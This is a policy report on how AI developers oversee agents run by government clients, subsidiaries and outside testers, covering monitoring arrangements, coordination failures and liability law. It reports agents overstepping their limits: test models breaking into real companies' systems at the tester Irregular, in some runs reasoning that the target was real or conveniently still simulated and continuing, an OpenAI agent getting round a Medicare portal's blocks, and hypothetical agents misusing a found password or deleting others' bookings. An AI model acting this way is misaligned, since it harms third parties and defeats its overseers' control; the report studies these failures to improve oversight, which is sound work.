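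On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably grant it. In a television interview that day, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic was still a risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors that the surviving designation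 remains in force for them.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the department use its system for "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. OpenAI says it nevertheless rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

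The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen the limit. On 2 March, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data the government buys, and said the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

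OpenAI puts more weight on engineering than on contract wording. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers aboard a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI argues that these measures protect better than the usage policies that it says other developers mainly rely on.

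If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, it preserves far more of the developer's oversight than Claude Gov did. A cleared researcher could read a transcript, recognise a fault and adjust a classifier without waiting for the client to complain. But "in the loop" could mean anything from reading alerts every day to giving advice on request. OpenAI does not specify in its account, last updated on 2 March, how many such researchers there are, whether they may halt an agent, or what they may tell colleagues without clearances. This is also one party's description of its own contract, while the account of Claude Gov rests on facts that neither side disputed in court.

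| Check | Claude Gov, from the undisputed facts | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what users ask | Anthropic cannot | Unknown; cleared staff probably can in some cases |
| Automated monitoring | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see; blocks nothing | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers; who reads the results is unknown |
| Updates | Anthropic supplies a replacement model, which others test | OpenAI updates the classifiers; the route for new models is unknown |
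| Halting the model | Anthropic cannot | OpenAI may end the contract after a violation; whether its staff can halt an agent is unknown |
| Incident reports | The department gives feedback | Probably through cleared staff; the procedure is unknown |

### Proxy boards for foreign-owned contractors

The US government has long restricted what some owners can see inside their own companies. A foreign firm can own an American contractor that does classified work, provided the contractor accepts limits on the owner's influence. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) traces these limits to the government's operating manual for industrial security, which covers companies that hold or seek a clearance. A rule the government proposed in May 2026 would apply these limits to more companies.

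The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also granted Anthropic its clearance, chooses the arrangement according to how much power the owner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the strictest versions. Under a proxy agreement, three American citizens with clearances and no previous ties to either company sit on the contractor's board and vote the foreign owner's shares. They run the business without the owner, whose approval they need only for a few decisions:

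- selling the company or a substantial part of its assets
- pledging its shares as security for a debt
- merging or reorganising it
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy

A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees. A special security agreement is looser and lets the owner keep one or two directors on the board. These directors have a voice in the business but no access to classified information, and they serve alongside three independent outside directors and one or two cleared company officers.

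In each arrangement, the cleared directors form a government security committee. It oversees classified work, decides how much notice the owner must give before visiting, and uses a plan covering email, telephone and video calls between the two companies. The contractor reports on its compliance and undergoes a review every year, and the agreement expires after five years. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, the independent directors must also make sure that the agency is told of any known attempt to break the agreement.

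An AI developer could copy the committee by appointing a few cleared directors and safety researchers, giving them authority to stop its classified agents, and having them certify each year that someone had read the logs and followed up on the alerts. The chief executive would know who was responsible and whether they had done the work, without learning what the agents were for. OpenAI's cleared researchers might already do part of this job.

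The purpose of the foreign-ownership rules is harder to apply to AI developers. The rules keep information from an owner who doesn't need it, but a developer needs some of what its agents' behaviour in classified work reveals. If an agent ignores an instruction because of a flaw in its training, the copies that the developer sells to hospitals and banks may have the same flaw. A proxy board would keep that information from the developer, so any such flaw would remain. The board's members must also have no earlier connection with the company, which rules out the engineers most likely to recognise a fault in the model.

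A contractor under a proxy agreement must also be able to operate without its foreign owner, but a team that runs an agent can seldom operate without the developer because it can't retrain the model. An annual review can establish whether managers followed a communications plan, but an agent may copy a database between committee meetings. The annual certificate would therefore need to be backed by continuous monitoring, with someone who has a security clearance responding to alerts.

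### An engineer who may not tell the safety team

Suppose a developer lends an engineer with a security clearance to a military client. An agent there sorts aircraft maintenance records and has permission to read one database. The engineer notices that the agent found a password in a mechanic's note and used it to open a second database. Neither her manager nor the developer's safety team has a clearance. The safety team would badly want to know that the agent used a password nobody had given it, but the transcript also names the aircraft, their faults and the second database, all of which are secret.

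Her quickest option is to tell the client's security officer, who can revoke the agent's access within minutes. That deals with the immediate danger, but the developer may learn nothing from it. The client might blame the event on a badly stored password, change the password and restart the agent.

If the developer has a cleared safety researcher with a need to know, the engineer can show her everything. The researcher can judge whether the fault lies in the model or in the way the client set up the agent. She may then face the same barrier, since the people who train the model can't see her evidence. She could ask them to test how agents handle stray passwords, but they would have to trust her that the test matters, and the client might object that even the request reveals something.

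The engineer could instead write an unclassified summary and ask the client to approve it: "During a read-only task, the agent used a password that it found in a file." This would help the safety team, but it leaves out the instructions and earlier steps that might explain the behaviour. Approval could take weeks. The client would also control the wording and might want to leave out that its staff had stored a password in a maintenance note.

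Recreating the event avoids some of these losses. With the client's consent, the engineer builds an unclassified test with invented records and a planted password. If the agent misuses the password again, the safety team gets a complete transcript with no classified information. If it doesn't, nobody outside the barrier can tell whether the test lacked some detail of the real files or the government's version of the model behaves differently.

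When the client refuses all of this, the engineer may still be able to warn her manager that something is wrong without describing it. As her line manager, he can ask the client for a meeting or withdraw the developer's staff. But he has to weigh an unknown danger against a valuable contract, and after several such warnings he may stop acting on them. The engineer might also complain to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog. An inspector with the right clearance could read the full transcript, but would be better able to judge the client's conduct than a flaw in the model, and the developer might still not learn of the problem.

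The client and the developer could save time by agreeing on a short incident form before the agent starts work. The form might record the model's version, the kind of permission the agent exceeded, and whether a person or a program stopped it, with no names, places or file contents. The client's security staff would still have to check each completed form, because a harmless-looking entry can be revealing in context, but they would read a few lines instead of a transcript. No such form appears in OpenAI's announcement or in the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, though the two companies may have private procedures that serve the same purpose.

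## Coordination gaps

A coordination gap occurs when two units need information or action from each other and do not get it in time. Secrecy rules cause some gaps, as when the engineer could not show a transcript to the developer's safety team. Others result from ordinary mistakes, such as a setting that nobody checked or an email sent to the wrong address.

Suppose a developer's subsidiary runs an agent that pays invoices for a client. The developer forbids its agents to contact outside services, but the subsidiary's engineers joined through an acquisition and have never seen the rule, so they connect the agent to a translation website. This gap is an unknown rule. A second gap is an unseen agent, whose conduct never comes to the notice of the developer's safety staff. Even if the engineers know the rule, the agent may break it, and the safety staff won't be able to respond.

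Sometimes both companies can read the logs but neither does, because the subsidiary believes that the developer's automated monitors cover the client's site and the developer believes that the subsidiary has someone on duty. This gap, an assumed watcher, is hard to find by asking, since each company will honestly answer that someone is monitoring the agent. A misdirected warning occurs when someone notices the problem but reports it to a person who can't deal with it, such as a salesman at the client. The sender may then consider the matter closed while the agent keeps running.

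### The tests at Irregular

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests at Irregular, an outside company in Tel Aviv that developers contract to assess models before release. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded Irregular in 2023, and it has roughly 45 employees.

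The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Irregular's account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, focuses on one scenario, in which the model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name that they believed matched no real company, but it matched a little-known internet domain. The model's instructions gave the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs, the model stayed at those addresses. In a handful, it targeted the real domain instead, and because the machines had an internet connection, it got in.

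*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an exercise that Anthropic and the tester, Irregular, had each partly set up. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access, and neither company knew that the prompt was wrong. According to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), OpenAI also blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular for a test in which the model's instructions described a simulation but the machines were online.

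Accounts differ on why the machines were online. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Lahav attributed the fault to human error and time pressure, and said the "isolation guards" were not set up as intended. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. But an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the test environment had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of the models' abilities, and that the companies "hadn't fully aligned".

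If Lahav is right, Irregular knew that the test should be sealed and failed to seal it. If the source is right, Irregular may have wanted the connection without realising that the developers expected none, so the problem would be a rule it didn't know about. The two accounts could both be partly true, because Irregular called the access unintentional but also argued that realistic tests sometimes need the internet.

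Monitoring was too limited to catch the error. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's public versions, because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do unhindered. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

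Irregular gives a reason why reviewing more runs might not have been enough. In a hacking test, most of what a model does looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring software flags permitted actions along with forbidden ones. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic later found six bad runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read a random 5% of those runs would have had about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would still have had to recognise it.

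### Anthropic's three breaches

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third.

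The earliest incidents dated to April, so between 88 and 117 days passed from the first incident until Anthropic notified the victims. Only the last three of those days came after Anthropic had found the incidents.

Each incident involved a different model and a different fictional scenario. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of the real company whose name Irregular had accidentally used, obtained credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It did this in four runs. In each, its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and it continued.

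Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. The model had considered early on that publishing the code on the real internet would be wrong, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its simulated target, searched online for others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

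Anthropic at first described these events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their makers intend. A month later, it named operational security as one failure and added two alignment issues: reasoning that conveniently preserved the models' belief that they were in a simulation, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better coordination with Irregular would have kept the models off the internet, but even with internet access, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done less damage.

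### How the news reached Meta, OpenAI and Google

Irregular had other clients using the same tests. It told the press that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, so the warning seems to have passed from OpenAI's public disclosure to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and then to Anthropic's competitors. On 4 August, OpenAI announced that Irregular had found a case in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company.

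Meta disclosed a similar incident within days. In Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), the company says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the internal environment of the company it entered. Irregular's spokesperson attributed the incident to the same test environment fault as the other cases.

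*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. On 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it waited for its customers to comment before making its own statement, out of respect for their procedures. A tester with four rival clients can warn each of them privately, but it can hardly announce one client's incident before that client does.

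| Developer | What its models entered | Who found the breach | When the victims learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic had not reached the third by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A real website | Irregular, according to OpenAI | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside company's service | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
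| Google | Systems of three companies, in May | Unknown; Irregular told the developers in late July | Unknown | 18 September |

Irregular says it made sure the affected parties received notice, but gives no date. Models from several developers had attacked the domain that matched the fictional company's name, so the domain's owner might have heard from several companies at once, or each company might have left the notification to another. Anthropic's notices of 27 July rule out the second possibility for the organisations it managed to reach.

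Irregular says that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not make several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents came from three scenarios. A better choice of company name would have prevented only one of them, while cutting the internet connection would have prevented all three.

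Because the problem had a common cause, one correction at Irregular protected all the developers. Lahav says the correction took less than a day. The common cause was also a weakness, because with four in-house testing teams, an error in one team's machines would have affected only that team.

Incidents can also happen when the tester knows that the agent has internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet in one of its own tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. In the cases the institute reported, it worked with GitHub to remove what an agent had left on the site and to notify the users the agent had interacted with, according to Axios.

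### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI ran the agent in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, so there was no separate unit between the agent and the company's safety staff. The case therefore shows which gaps can occur within a developer's normal chain of command.

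The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. It first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which blocked some of its requests, and found a way around the block. It retrieved aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, some of them non-public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect relatively minor.

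Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Times in the table are Australian Eastern Standard Time. The breach took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. It was still 18 June in San Francisco, which is probably why some reports give the earlier date.

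| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 June | OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI's internal record | OpenAI's email to Services Australia, 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email | Services Australia reads it, 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| Services Australia reads the email | It takes the portal offline, 15 September, 6 p.m. | 4 days and 4 hours |
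| Portal offline | The prime minister's office learns of the breach, 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI discovered the breach while searching past evaluation and training runs, numbering in the billions, in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age reported that OpenAI said in October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing for the review, and that it had by then informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If a monitor had raised an alarm on 19 June, OpenAI would have avoided most of the 54-day delay.

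Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received the email at an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Its security team found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox the following afternoon, spent the next few days checking whether the weakness was real, and rated the incident "low" in impact. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the incident at 5.26 p.m. on 15 September, half an hour before the portal went offline.

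Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the breach and that the way it reported was unacceptable. His office went uninformed much longer because of the delay than because OpenAI wrote to the inbox. The office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, and for the first 83 of those days OpenAI had told nobody in the Australian government. If OpenAI had telephoned a minister on 10 September instead of writing to the inbox, the news would have reached the top of the government at most nine days sooner.

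Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. He also said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Together, these reasons explain most of what OpenAI did after discovering the breach, since staff who saw a technical fault would naturally write to a security inbox, and would wait to do so if they wanted more facts.

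The security team was suited to handle a report of a weak website, and it closed the weakness within six days of the email. But it was the wrong recipient for the news that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system, because it could not negotiate with OpenAI on the government's behalf or ask whether the company had broken the law. The staff who sorted an inbox for tips from the public also had little reason to hurry.

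Officials in Canberra made much the same judgement as OpenAI's staff. On 19 September, a representative of Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, asked the agency's head of information security whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying and containing the matter as a cyber incident. The institute learned of the matter that day, nine days after OpenAI's email.

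The government did not notice the agent either. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The portal had refused the agent's requests, but no one at Services Australia appears to have known at the time about the refusals or what the agent did next.

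### What a new reporting line would have changed

| Case | Unknown rule | Unseen agent | Assumed watcher | Misdirected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Possible; accounts of the error differ | Yes, from April to July | Possible; neither company has said so | No |
| OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models at Irregular | Possible, for the same reason | Yes, until late July | Possible | Unknown |
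| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | No sign of one | Yes, for up to 54 days | No sign of one | Yes, in part |

If the engineers who built the test at Irregular had answered to Anthropic's head of security, one manager would have been responsible for both the prompt and the machines, and could have ordered a check that they agreed. That might well have fixed the mismatch, whether it came from an unknown rule or from a mistake in applying a known one. However, Anthropic also found misconfigurations in the sealed environments of its own internal evaluations, and its models had used them. The people who made those errors presumably already answered to Anthropic's managers, though none of the errors led to a breach of outside systems.

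The same manager could also have named the person who was to read the logs. This would have ended the confusion if each company was relying on the other to read them, but the evidence that they were is indirect. Anthropic says it had depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which Irregular was in charge of. That fits equally well with Anthropic assuming that Irregular was reading the logs or giving little thought to who would.

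A different reporting line would have helped less with the unseen agents, because Anthropic already had the transcripts. Once it decided to search them, it found all three incidents within two days, without needing authority over Irregular's staff. From April to July, it had lacked a reason to search them and a tool to do so automatically.

Evidence is harder to share after an incident when the developer and the tester are separate companies. A manager can tell an employee to hand over a transcript, but two companies need to agree on terms, and Irregular now wants the industry to do so in advance. Anthropic and Irregular still managed to investigate together. If Irregular had been part of Anthropic, it would not have been testing models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and could not have warned them in July. Outsiders would also have given less weight to its findings about Claude.

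OpenAI already had the reporting lines that a reorganiser might want, yet the agent went unnoticed for up to 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew of the problem but warned nobody. This delay does not fit neatly under any of the four forms. The closest is a misdirected warning, which a better contact list helps prevent, but a warning delayed to gather more facts needs a deadline.

OpenAI's later changes support the same conclusion. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened. As a result, he said, it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but Kwon attributed the improvement to the alarm and the notification rule, and did not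 attribute it to a change in reporting lines.

The Australian side also had a chain of command. Services Australia answers to Gallagher, who as a minister answers to the prime minister. The agency's executives first arranged to raise the breach with her office at a regular catch-up on 17 September, two days after confirming the weakness. Her staff told the prime minister's office on 19 September.

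## Accountability gaps and the law

An accountability gap exists when an agent does harm and no identifiable person or body is obliged to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. After the Medicare breach, Australia's parliament could question OpenAI because the same company had trained the model, run the agent and found the fault. When a separate unit runs the agent, several companies may have contributed to the harm, and each can truthfully say that another was responsible. Some of the confusion arises because "responsible" has several meanings.

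### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), distinguished senses of responsibility using the example of a sea captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. The captain was responsible for the ship because looking after it was his job, responsible for the loss because he caused it, and responsible in law because a court could punish him or make him pay. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), described accountability as a relationship in which a person must explain their conduct to someone who can question them, judge the answer and impose consequences.

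In the tests at Irregular, these senses applied differently to Irregular and Anthropic. The break-ins happened partly because the machines were connected to the internet, Anthropic's prompt was inaccurate, and the models carried on. Irregular was responsible for configuring the machines. Anthropic gave the public a detailed explanation, although it had not configured them. Neither company's account settles whether anyone legally owes the victims money.

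A company can also owe money without doing anything its managers would recognise as wrong. An employer normally pays for harm an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer trained and supervised her well. Conversely, a safety researcher who neglected the task of reading an agent's logs may owe the victim nothing personally.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little of what happened. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats a clerk who objected to a decision the same as the director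 who overruled him.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examined the usual excuses officials give: that someone else would have done the same thing, that they only gave advice, that they did not know, or that they had no choice. He accepted some of these in some circumstances, but did not think ignorance excused an official who should have known that such mistakes were likely.

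A separate unit increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome and makes their excuses more plausible. A head of security who advises a subsidiary but has no direct authority over it can truthfully claim to have only given advice. The subsidiary's engineer may also be telling the truth when she says she never saw the developer's test results. The chief executive of a single company can at least answer for all of it, but with two companies that responsibility is split between two chief executives, and each may have lawyers who advise against admitting anything before the other does.

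Thompson returned to the problem in 2014, in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and put more weight on the responsibility of people who design and oversee organisations. By that reasoning, an executive who created a separate unit would be answerable for not assigning anyone to read the logs, even if she had never heard of the agent that caused the damage.

Helen Nissenbaum observed in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that people blame the computer for harm that human decisions made possible. An AI agent is even easier to blame because it chooses many of its own steps and can write a plausible explanation for them.

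### One agent, four parties

A developer owns 80% of a subsidiary that installs agents for other businesses. One client, a furniture wholesaler, wants an agent to find and cancel duplicate delivery bookings. The subsidiary's engineer connects the agent to a haulage company's booking system, using a login that the wholesaler obtained for an old joint project. The login can edit every customer's bookings. One night the agent deletes 6,000 bookings that belong to other customers, and the haulage company loses $2 million.

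Each party contributed to what happened. The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes exceeded the limits of clean-up tasks, and the developer mentioned this on page 90 of a technical document. The subsidiary gave its engineer two weeks for the job and had no rule about logins to other companies' systems. The engineer chose the login because arranging a narrower one would have taken another week. The wholesaler approved the list of permissions, then turned off the step that required a person to confirm each deletion, because it slowed the work.

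| Party | What it controlled | Its best defence | The answer to that defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, its documentation and access to the model | It disclosed the weakness and did not choose the login | It knew that subsidiaries would install the model and could have given them a plain warning |
| Subsidiary | The engineer's deadline, training and rules | The client approved the permissions and removed the safeguard | It was the expert, and the client relied on it |
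| Engineer | The login and the agent's instructions | She followed normal practice, met her deadline and had no warning about the model | She knew that the login reached other customers' bookings |
| Client | The approval step and the agent's daily use | It bought the system because it lacked the skill to build one | It turned off a safeguard whose purpose was obvious |

All four defences are partly true. If any one party had acted differently, the bookings would probably have survived, so each was a cause in the ordinary sense. The tasks shared a login, which the engineer chose and the client approved. The wholesaler may have to explain itself under its contract with the haulage company. The other three have no such contract, so the haulage company might not learn the developer's name until it sues.

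In a Californian court, the haulage company could sue the wholesaler for misusing the login, the subsidiary for the engineer's negligence, and the developer for its own negligence in supplying the model. It could also sue the engineer personally, although plaintiffs seldom pursue an employee when her employer has more money. Under California's Civil Code, defendants who share liability for the same harm are each liable for all of the economic loss, so the haulage company could collect the full $2 million from any of them able to pay. The defendants would then dispute how to divide the loss among themselves.

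AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system acted by itself. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much fault lies with others.

The haulage company's main difficulty might be that its loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. The haulage company's claim could proceed if a court treated the deleted bookings as damaged property or found a special relationship between the parties. Otherwise, the company might be able to recover only from the wholesaler, even if it knew exactly who caused the loss.

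### When a parent pays for its subsidiary

Owning 80% of the subsidiary does not by itself make the developer liable for the subsidiary's debts. Under limited liability, a shareholder can ordinarily lose only the money it invested, whether it is a parent company or an individual. If agents caused $300 million of damage and the subsidiary had $50 million in assets and insurance, the victims could be left $250 million short even though the parent could afford to pay the difference.

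Courts disregard the separation between a parent company and its subsidiary when it is a pretence, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. California courts ask whether the two companies have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and whether treating them as separate would be unjust. They look for mixed bank accounts, ignored formalities and a subsidiary that never had enough money for its risks. They would probably not pierce the veil of a subsidiary with its own directors, accounts and several billion dollars, like the OpenAI Deployment Company.

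A parent company can also be liable for its own actions, without a court having to pierce the corporate veil. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that a subsidiary had owned. The parent would not be liable as an operator merely because it controlled the subsidiary, but it could be if it had managed the plant's pollution itself. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, partly because an environmental manager who worked only for the parent had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's toxic waste.

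The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), in which Zambian villagers sued the British parent of a copper-mining company over polluted water. The judges let the case proceed, reasoning that a parent may owe a duty of care to outsiders if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant work. It may also owe one if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries but does not.

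Under the two decisions, a court is more likely to find that an AI developer took part in a subsidiary's work if the developer's safety staff review every permission the subsidiary grants. If they stay away, the developer is safer from that claim, but the agents may be more dangerous. *Vedanta* reduces the advantage of staying away for a developer that advertises its oversight, and so does the developer's separate duty as the maker of the model. In the haulage case, the developer's strongest link to the damage is that it knew about the model's weakness and gave a poor warning, which would be true whether it owned 80% of the subsidiary or none.

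An engineer lent to a subsidiary but still on the developer's payroll may legally have two employers. Either or both may have to pay for her negligence, depending on who had the right to control the work. The developer may therefore remain liable even if she works at the subsidiary's office and takes daily instructions from it.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Regulators often impose duties before any harm occurs, and they have to decide which company owes those duties. Under the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), that depends mainly on the company's role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market under its own name or, for a system, puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, which can be the same company, uses an AI system "under its authority" for professional purposes.

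In the haulage case, the developer is the provider of the model no matter who installs the agent, so it must document the model and inform companies that build on it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The subsidiary is probably the provider of the agent, since it built a system on the model, but the client could be the provider instead if it commissioned the agent and put it into service under its own name. The client is the deployer because it uses the agent in its business.

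The Act's heavier duties for systems cover only uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and they do not apply yet. When they do, a deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents. An agent that cancels furniture deliveries would probably fall outside the high-risk class, so the wholesaler would have none of these duties.

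Moving an agent to another company can therefore change who has the duties of a deployer or system provider, but not who has those of the model's provider. A subsidiary that heavily retrains the model may also become a model provider for its modification. The European Commission's guidelines apply a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

The Act applies less clearly to a developer's own use of its agents. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. According to a recital, which explains the law without creating duties, a developer also need not treat a model as placed on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent working at a client's site is hard to describe as purely internal, so the Act may apply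 more clearly to a subsidiary's work for clients than to a developer's own programming agents.

The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes into more detail about who does what inside a developer. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to demonstrate that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories with the most capable models promise to allocate four tasks:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk, for example through a committee of the board
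- owning the risks, which falls to executives such as the head of research or product
- supporting and monitoring that work, led by someone who does not also run research or products
- checking that the whole arrangement functions, for example through internal audit

These tasks must be clear at all levels of the organisation, and the people who do them must have enough staff, money and access to information. The arrangement would help with the problem of many hands, because an executive responsible for a risk could not easily claim to have only advised on it. But it fits a developer's main structure better than a part-owned subsidiary, whose managers answer to another board. A signatory could extend the tasks to the subsidiary through a contract, which could usefully name the senior manager responsible for each agent.

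### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It imposes most of its duties on a "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest rules apply to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, "together with its affiliates", exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

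An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Because affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, a group with $900 million in revenue cannot avoid the law by putting its model training in a company that earns $100 million and claiming to be small. However, an affiliate does not take on the developer's duties merely because its revenue is counted.

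A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer handles risks from using its models internally. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

If the developer moves its agents to a subsidiary, it still owes these duties, because it trained the model. Which duties cover the subsidiary's work depends on whether the subsidiary counts as part of the developer or as a third party. The law does not define "internal use", and it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. If the subsidiary is part of the developer, its agents belong in the quarterly summary, and if it is a third party, the developer must publish a report on a new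 model when it supplies the model to the subsidiary. A developer might argue that the subsidiary is neither, but the legislature is unlikely to have intended the gap this would leave.

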